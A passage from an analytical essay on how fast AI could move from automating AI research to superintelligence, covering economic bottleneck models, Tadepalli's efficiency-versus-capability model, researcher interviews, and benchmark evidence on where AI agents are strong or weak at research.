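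where a and b are the weights of the two inputs and add up to 1. The lower ρ is, the worse each input is at replacing the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose −0.5 for his 2023 model of takeoff because it fits the most similar parts of the economy.

Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. With ρ at −0.5 and a fixed amount of compute, a hundred times as much labour raises output only 3.3 times, and even unlimited labour could not raise it more than fourfold. If compute has a weight of only 0.1, the ceiling is 100 times the starting output. The same value of ρ can imply a severe bottleneck or a mild one, depending on the weights. It is unclear which is closer to the truth, because AI companies publish little about how they divide their research spending, and a study of substitutability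 between labour and compute was inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are a potential bottleneck but think AI could find ways around it. One argument for this is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If an experiment needs a tenth of the compute, a company can run ten times as many. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, more efficient algorithms may not increase the number a company can run. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether more efficient algorithms increase that number.

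Even if AI discovers better algorithms, it may need larger training runs to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that recent algorithms have brought much larger gains to big models than to small ones. Suppose, as an extreme case, that

capability = training compute × (algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller)

If training compute is 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until training compute grows too. In this case, a software intelligence explosion would soon stop.

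But the historical pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were building larger models every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that got more out of a fixed supply. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that past improvements depended on scale therefore doesn't show that future ones must.

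Training takes months, which also limits the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson have considered AI that speeds up its own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last, but Ord expects training time to stop shrinking at some minimum.

Limits on compute are therefore a strong argument against a takeoff of days or weeks, but a weaker one against a takeoff of a year or more. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company would have many more chips by the end of a takeoff that long. More capable AI can also bring in money to buy chips, which adds another, slower feedback loop, though political opposition or a shortage of electricity could interrupt it.

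### How long takeoff lasts in these models

Davidson's 2023 model ranks every AI system on one scale of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. He estimated that AI able to do all human jobs would need between ten and a billion times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. He expected the progress from 20% to all jobs to take about three years.

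From there to superintelligence, he expected a further one to twelve months. A rough calculation from his work shows why:

1. About 20,000 skilled researchers might double the efficiency of AI software in two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work.
2. By the time AGI arrives, ideas might be 100 times harder to find, so a doubling would take 4 million researcher-years.
3. The chips used to train the first AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it, even with only a tenth of them assigned to software research.
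4. If each copy does as much as one person, the next doubling takes about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

The result depends heavily on how well the copies can work in parallel. At the assumed difficulty, the original 20,000 people would need 200 years for a doubling. Replacing them with 100 million copies gives 5,000 times as many workers. If the copies duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is 0.5, they are only about 71 times as productive as the original team, and the doubling takes nearly three years.

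Davidson's forecast is now mainly of historical interest. He expected investors to recognize the importance of AI around 2034, and by 2023 that date already looked much too late. But the logic of the last step still underlies many forecasts of a short takeoff.

The single scale allows for some unevenness before AGI, because different jobs become possible at different levels of effective compute. If AI is much better suited to some work than to the rest, the distance between performing 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks is larger and takes longer to cover. This unevenness can't slow the step from AGI to superintelligence, because Davidson defines AGI as AI that performs about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a professional. On a looser definition of early AGI, part of the preceding three years would belong to the passage to superintelligence.

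*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models AI as gradually taking over from human researchers as it becomes more efficient. This avoids an abrupt start, but AI's contribution still depends on its overall efficiency rather than on separate skills. The size of the explosion also depends on how far software can improve. The paper's estimates of this limit came largely from interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. In a reply to readers, one of the paper's authors called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

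The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI that fully automates coding. The 2026 update measures takeoff from that milestone to AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period may start before early AGI and ends before superintelligence, so its length is not directly comparable with Davidson's one to twelve months.

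In August 2026, the forecasters began accounting for the time needed to train each new AI model, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also suspected that real AI research has delays that the forecasting model omits, so he gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. To allow for AI speeding up chip development, he capped each takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. As a result, at most three-quarters of his simulated takeoffs can be shorter than six months, and at most half can be longer than five years.

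These limits are judgements about what the equations leave out, and they are wide enough to include both sides of most arguments about takeoff. The underlying estimates are also fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the earlier AI Futures model, changing one uncertain parameter about how quickly time horizons would grow could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2026 update gives more weight to the speedup that AI provides in coding.

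The AI Futures model also represents capability with more than one number, treating coding and research judgement as separate skills. METR's simpler model does not separate them, so its author uses it to predict when AI will automate research but not how quickly superintelligence will follow.

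## When the weakest research skill sets the pace

The third premise of the doubt about takeoff is that AI R&D needs AI's weak skills as well as its strong ones. If so, how much a weak skill slows research depends on what share of the work AI cannot do, and on how well doing more of the work it can do makes up for that.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl considered jobs that many processors can share only in part. If N processors make a fraction p of the work N times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

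1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to AI-assisted work, with AI agents in place of processors. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days and AI can do 50 days of the work. Even if the AI works instantly, people still need 50 days for the rest, so the project goes only twice as fast. If AI can do 90 days' worth, 10 days remain and the project goes ten times as fast.

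| Share of the work AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The maximum speedup grows fastest when the automated share of the work is already high. Raising that share from 50% to 60% increases the maximum from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases it from 10 to 100 times. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this gives AI companies a growing incentive to hand over whatever people still do. They cite a report from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Taken at face value, that figure means a faster Claude could make those sessions at most 1.25 times as fast, while removing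 the wait could make them five times as fast. Waiting probably slows research less than this suggests, because one person can run several sessions at once and an idle session does not always delay a project.

The same group, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that companies have handed over decisions to AI less than any other part of AI R&D. People still set the broader research directions and approve the most consequential steps. Companies do this partly out of caution, so it does not prove that AI would decide badly.

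Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a company can reorganise its research around what AI does easily. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this to Gustafson's law (1988), which describes how people use extra processors to take on more work in the same time. The paper predicts that extra agents will help with routine work but not with exploring new ideas. If they also help with exploration, Amdahl's limits are too strict.

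### Weak links

The formula that combines labour and compute can also combine tasks. Economists often state substitutability as an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, instead of ρ. Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. If σ is 0, extra work on one task alone achieves nothing. If σ is between 0 and 1, the extra work helps up to a limit, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

With two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, for example,

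total output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the output on each task. If both are 1, the total is 1. If a rises to 100, the total rises only to 1.98, and no value of a can lift it above 2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links", because even infinite output on some of them leaves the total finite. One of the two is Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research underlies much of the work on takeoff.

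Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in the history of the American economy. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Improving the machines that did already automated tasks achieved little by itself, and most of the growth came from moving more tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

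Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future show the same pattern. If AI continues the historical trend, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until about 2060 and only once machines take over the last weak links. These dates are for an economy full of physical work, so they are a poor guide to when AI research might accelerate. The historical estimates are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify the tasks that businesses automated each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

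Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that growth in their model can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

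### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this kind of task model to AI research. Tadepalli objects that single-number models let quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

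His model works like this:

1. AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. This share is what he means by *capability*.
2. A fixed stock of chips runs the AI researchers. *Efficiency* is the research output that each unit of computing power supplies on the tasks AI can do.
3. Efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips gives X, the size of the AI workforce in human-researcher equivalents. The number of human researchers, L, is also fixed.
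4. The company assigns people and chips so as to produce as much research as possible. When AI labour is plentiful, people do only the tasks that AI cannot.
5. The research improves AI technology, which raises both capability and efficiency, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose that efficiency rises without limit while capability stays the same. The AI workforce becomes enormous, but people still do the remaining tasks at human speed. Research output then approaches a ceiling of

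L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is 10 times what the people could produce alone, in agreement with Amdahl's law. The tenfold gain comes from moving everyone to the remaining tenth of the work, where each task now gets ten times as many people. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, abundant AI work on the other tasks also makes up for some of the remaining shortage of human work. This raises the ceiling by a further factor of about 37, to about 370 times.

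If capability rises while efficiency stays the same, AI can do more kinds of work, but the chips still supply the same total amount of AI labour. The company therefore has to spread that labour more thinly. Research output can never exceed L + X, the combined labour of people and AI. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because nothing else in the model adds AI researchers.

The table applies his formula with σ at 0.61. Each figure is research output compared with what the human staff would produce alone.

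| Size of AI workforce compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

Large gains require both a large AI workforce and high capability. Raising capability from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing when the workforce is small, and if capability stays at 50%, an unlimited workforce does little better than one ten times the size of the human staff.

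### The conditions for an explosion

A software intelligence explosion needs more than one large gain, because each improvement has to pay for the next. As in the single-number growth equation, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. An explosion then requires both

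- λ × η > β
- λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

With invented values of 1 for λ and 0.5 for β, η has to exceed 0.5. If σ is 0, μ also has to exceed 0.5. If σ is 0.61, μ has to exceed only about 0.2, because the human share is less of an obstacle when tasks can partly replace one another.

Tadepalli also expresses the conditions as *returns*. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the lower of the two, which has to be above 1.

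In this model, an explosion is possible even though people never drop out completely. The human share can fall from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, and the ceiling rises each time. This helps reconcile the economists' results. Weak links prevent an explosion unless the human share keeps falling fast enough. Eth and Davidson started from AI that already does all the research, so we can't use their condition to tell whether partial automation is advancing fast enough.

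### What the calibration found

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli looks at how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at the same level of performance. He averages four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has doubled slightly more often than research effort, and the efficiency returns are 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute. He assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and he estimates how much research work consists of tasks of each length. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better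 software and counts only that share, because the rest comes from more training compute and an explosion has to continue on a fixed stock of chips. The capability returns come to 3.45, so doubling research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

Both returns are above 1, but the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges and counted how often each condition held.

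| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in the comparison between the two conditions, where efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

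These figures are evidence against the view that missing skills are the main obstacle. They suggest that AI is taking over research tasks quickly enough but may not be becoming cheap enough to run. If cost is the limit, an AI system with perfectly even skills would face it too, and unevenness would matter much less to the speed of takeoff than the argument from spiky profiles implies.

But the estimates of efficiency differ widely. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. The table shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would imply by itself.

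| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open AI models that reach a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

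Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate based on running costs because it is closest to the quantity his model uses, though it covers few AI models over a short period. The lowest estimate leaves out every improvement whose benefit depends on building larger AI models. If most future improvements are like that, the efficiency condition fails by a wide margin.

The capability estimate has a wider margin for error, but it also rests on little data. To estimate how much work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli fits a curve to only 15 METR tasks, those that take more than four hours and whose length people had measured. The longest takes 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 on its own would lower them to about 1.35. With either change alone, the returns still meet the condition for an explosion, but both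 together reduce them to about 0.5, which is too low.

No one has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, which gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 16 times at the low end of that range and about 760,000 times at the high end. *GATE* describes its use of a single, constant value as "quite simplified", since the way human and AI labour combine probably varies between tasks and over time.

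### Weaknesses that do not depend on length

A calculation that assumes AI can do every task up to some length leaves out spikiness. Under that assumption, AI is always weakest at the longest tasks and steadily becomes able to do them as its horizon grows. But a spiky system could rewrite a large program that would take an engineer two weeks and still fail at a ten-minute decision about which experiment to stop.

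METR's tasks make this problem worse, because they cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR acknowledges that, unlike much real work, the tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. AI tends to do best under these conditions. Tadepalli's capability returns therefore measure how quickly AI is extending its strong skills to longer tasks. They provide much weaker evidence about whether it is acquiring the skills in which it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues consider the same danger, that AI might become very good at certain kinds of optimisation without being able to make every kind of algorithmic improvement.

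In Tadepalli's defence, an AI system has to make many short decisions to complete a two-week project. It has to choose between designs, notice when an approach is failing and decide when to stop. A longer horizon is good evidence that research judgement is improving if judgement consists mostly of such choices, but even years of growth in the horizon would not be good evidence if judgement is mainly the ability to choose which project deserves two weeks.

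Suppose 5% of research work, spread across tasks of every length, needs a skill that AI never acquires. The table compares this case with Tadepalli's, starting when AI can do half of everything it could learn to do. The ceilings use a σ of 0.61.

| Doublings of the time horizon | Human share, no permanent weakness | Ceiling | Human share, 5% permanent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 times | 53% | 5 times |
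| 1 | 20% | 61 times | 24% | 38 times |
| 2 | 8% | 620 times | 13% | 200 times |
| 3 | 3% | 6,400 times | 8% | 630 times |
| 4 | 1% | 66,000 times | 6% | 1,200 times |
| No limit | Approaches 0% | None | 5% | 2,200 times |

At first, anyone measuring the share of research that AI can do might struggle to tell the two cases apart. Later, the permanent weakness makes an explosion impossible, because the human share stops shrinking and the ceiling stops rising. But acceleration ends only when research output has grown about 2,200-fold, compared with a limit of 20-fold when σ is 0.

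*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes a similar distinction for the whole economy. Partial automation can produce a very large one-time rise in output, even with severe bottlenecks, without permanently speeding up growth. For takeoff, the size of that one-time rise may be all that matters. If λ is 0.5, the progress a fixed human staff would make in ten years takes about 2.2 years with 20 times the research output and less than three months with 2,200 times. The three-month figure ignores the time that experiments and training take, so a real company could not work that fast. But even if a permanent weakness ruled out an intelligence explosion, the passage to superintelligence could still take only a few years.

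### Reasons for a lower ceiling

These ceilings depend on everyone moving to the work that AI cannot do. Tadepalli's model allows this because it treats human researchers as interchangeable, although he rejects that idea when he compares students with Radford. An engineer whose coding job AI has taken over may be bad at choosing research directions. If only a tenth of the staff can do the remaining 5% of the work, the ceiling falls from 20 times to 2 times when σ is 0, and from about 2,200 times to about 220 times when σ is 0.61. A rare human skill can therefore limit progress much more than its share of working hours suggests.

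Using extra work in place of judgement also means running more experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power they need. An AI system that cannot tell which of a hundred ideas is promising can write the code for all of them, but the company then has to find the chips to run a hundred experiments. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. He cites Whitfill and Wu (2025), who estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research staff. They obtained 2.58 when they counted all research compute but roughly 0 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The higher figure means that compute and staff replace one another easily, while the lower one means that extra AI researchers are almost useless without more chips.

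The model also omits one way that progress could be faster. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task. Tadepalli says this excludes an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which some other forecasts predict. An AI system that could pick the one promising idea out of a hundred would save 99 experiments, so judgement could affect the pace of research more than any other skill, whether AI lacks it or excels at it.

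### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought that less spiky AI would make rapid acceleration more likely. The founder reasoned that a system with uniform ability could improve itself in every necessary respect at once, whereas a spiky one would get stuck wherever it was weak.

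This is close to the third premise, and the weak-link formula partly supports it. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks with a σ of 0.5, people score 1 on both, and whoever is better at a task does it. One AI system is equally good at both tasks. Another has the same average score but never scores above 0.1 on one of them, so people always do that task.

| AI's average score | Research output with the even system | Research output with the spiky system |
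|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 |

As long as AI only matches people on average across skills, the spiky system is more useful, because it is far ahead at something and people can cover for its weakness. The even system overtakes it later, when progress is limited by how fast people can do the task the spiky system is weak at. The founder's view is therefore plausible for the later part of takeoff, but spikiness may help start the feedback loop.

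Nobody else in the study is reported as linking spikiness to acceleration in this way. But 15 of the 25 made a related distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Many described the missing ability as creativity, but two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad. One PhD student said this might last because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI systems tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to recognise the exceptional ideas.

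Others thought the weakness would disappear. A researcher at a leading AI company described a threshold at which AI can evaluate and rank its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, since he thought AI could make up for a lack of taste by searching through the many choices involved in training a model and keeping whatever worked. Computing power would then matter more, and it came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews.

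Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers knew more about recent progress, but sceptics pointed out that their employers have a financial reason to exaggerate it. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the counts do not show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews are also more than a year old, and AI has since become much better at research.

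One participant at a large technology company said that rising scores on a test of how well AI judges research ideas, rather than better coding, would change their mind. Rising scores in a field whose papers the AI had not seen in training would be especially persuasive.

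## How uneven AI systems are at AI research

The fourth premise of the doubt about takeoff is that AI's strong skills cannot quickly repair its weak ones. AI R&D is the best test of this, because a weakness there holds back the feedback loop. The work consists roughly of writing code, running experiments, improving a measurable target, choosing problems and judging results. AI is now very good at writing code and raising a score that a computer can calculate. It is much worse at choosing what to work on and recognising when a line of work has failed.

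Many of the most striking figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own staff using their own models and benefit from appearing ahead. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but independent researchers have run smaller tests that are easier to examine.

### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their value.

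Claude's share of the code can also overstate its share of the work. An engineer might spend the morning deciding what a program should do, ask Claude to write it, and spend the afternoon checking the result. Claude would have written all the code, but the engineer would still have worked a full day.

Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though some disagree. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is unsure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so sessions with mistakes that Claude tends to overlook may have been counted as successes.

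Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's engineers can review it, so the company now has Claude do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would also have missed about two-thirds of them.

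### Running experiments

AI can also do most of the practical work of an experiment. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic notes that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure measures only how long the agents ran, and an agent may achieve much more or much less than a person in eight hours.

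The agents still often need help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention may be one sentence of advice, so people did not necessarily do half the work. But the need for help limits how long people can leave an agent alone. If half of these tasks need no help, and needing help on one doesn't affect the next, an agent has only about a 3% chance of finishing a project of five such tasks without help.

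That half-year average may understate what the agents could do by the end, since OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July.

### Improving a measurable target

AI is strongest where a computer can score every attempt. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic reported these figures itself and warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't imply that training a large model would become 52 times as fast.

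AI has also improved code that experts had already worked on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites Google's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to programs and a computer tests them. Google said that AlphaEvolve had made one key routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

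Cunningham and Shetty also describe an experiment called autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026. He asked an agent to improve the training of a small language model, allowing about five minutes on one chip for each attempt. In about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had not found them himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

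Only about 3% of the changes were worth keeping. That hardly matters when each attempt takes five minutes, but if each took a day, the same 700 attempts would take almost two years on the same equipment. Many quick attempts can therefore make up for poor judgement, but this approach helps much less with ideas that researchers can test only in a training run lasting months.

Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a looser problem that still had a score. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. Claude agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written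 the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the training time from 45 minutes to less than two minutes. The contest's public records make it possible to compare AI's contributions with people's.

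METR (2026) used the contest to measure an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people only when the budget is smaller. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers suggested that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then ran agents six times, starting from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People could have made those gains for roughly $2,500 and $3,750. The expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to about $3,000, while all the human work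 on the contest has cost an estimated $250,000.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better harness would make the agents much cheaper but doubts that it would increase the largest speedup they could find. But the agents worked alone. The agents and a person steering them away from dead ends might together have achieved far more than either could alone.

People have also made much larger single improvements. In October 2024 a new training method called Muon cut the contest's training time by 21%, and developers have since used it for models thousands of times larger. Cunningham and Shetty contrast Muon with two contributions from AI systems, which saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by applying standard programming techniques. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon arrived when training still took half an hour and large gains were probably easier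 to find.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare this kind of research to picking apples. People can reach every apple on the tree, but they are slow. An agent is faster and cheaper but can reach only the low apples, which stand for improvements that are easy for AI. Their equation is

share of apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and their rates of finding unpicked apples are r_H and r_A. The part that begins with h covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the rest covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

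Suppose that the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). These values are invented.

| Units of money spent | Picked by an agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

The agent and the people do equally well at about five units of spending, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. Spending another five units on people would add 24 percentage points, while spending them on the agent would add less than half a point, because it has already achieved nearly everything it can. So even if one run of an agent is worth as much as one person, two runs can be worth much less than two people.

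The best plan is to spend money on the agent until the next unit would achieve more if spent on people. In the example, this happens after about 1.8 units. A company with 10 units to spend would pick 71% of the apples this way, compared with 63% using people alone. After the switch, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of money as they would have without the agent. The agent moves research forward once but doesn't permanently speed it up, and further automated progress requires a model that can reach higher.

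The speedrun may be an example. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents did about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The record later fell to 2,600, which the company describes as a human record, though people may have used AI to reach it.

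Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that an agent could replace about a week of skilled human work on a well-studied problem in March 2026. Elsewhere they say about a month, so the estimate is very rough. They expect overall progress to look fairly smooth despite these stalls because developers release new models often, human discoveries create new openings for agents, and AI helps people with their own research. The equation leaves out that help and the shortage of computing power for experiments.

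The feedback loop enters the model when the improvements go into the next agent and extend its reach. Let f be the amount of new improvement that becomes available when the agent's reach rises by one unit, and β the amount that each unit of improvement adds to the next agent's reach. Progress sustains itself without human help if

f × β > 1

If the product is 0.75, each generation gains three-quarters as much as the one before, and the total gain never exceeds four times the first. If the product is 1.2, each generation gains 20% more than the last. Measured in time horizons, gains grow from one generation to the next only if each doubling helps bring about more than one doubling in the next generation.

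Cunningham and Shetty do not estimate f or β, and f may vary with height. The loop could start while there were plenty of fairly easy improvements and stop at a height where there were few. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the same uncertainty in terms of a company's annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. If people have already found most of the practical improvements, a vast automated workforce might raise those gains by only 20%. If people have missed a great many, the gains could grow in proportion to the workforce.

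### Choosing problems and judging results

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on questions that came without a score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model that analyses tables could detect that new data differed from the data it was suited to.

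For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software fault. Their first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

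The agents did much worse when an idea ran into difficulty. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned the ideas when the results were poor. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The one studying tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

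AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents had the time and money to start again, but instead they narrowed their claims and added qualifications. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

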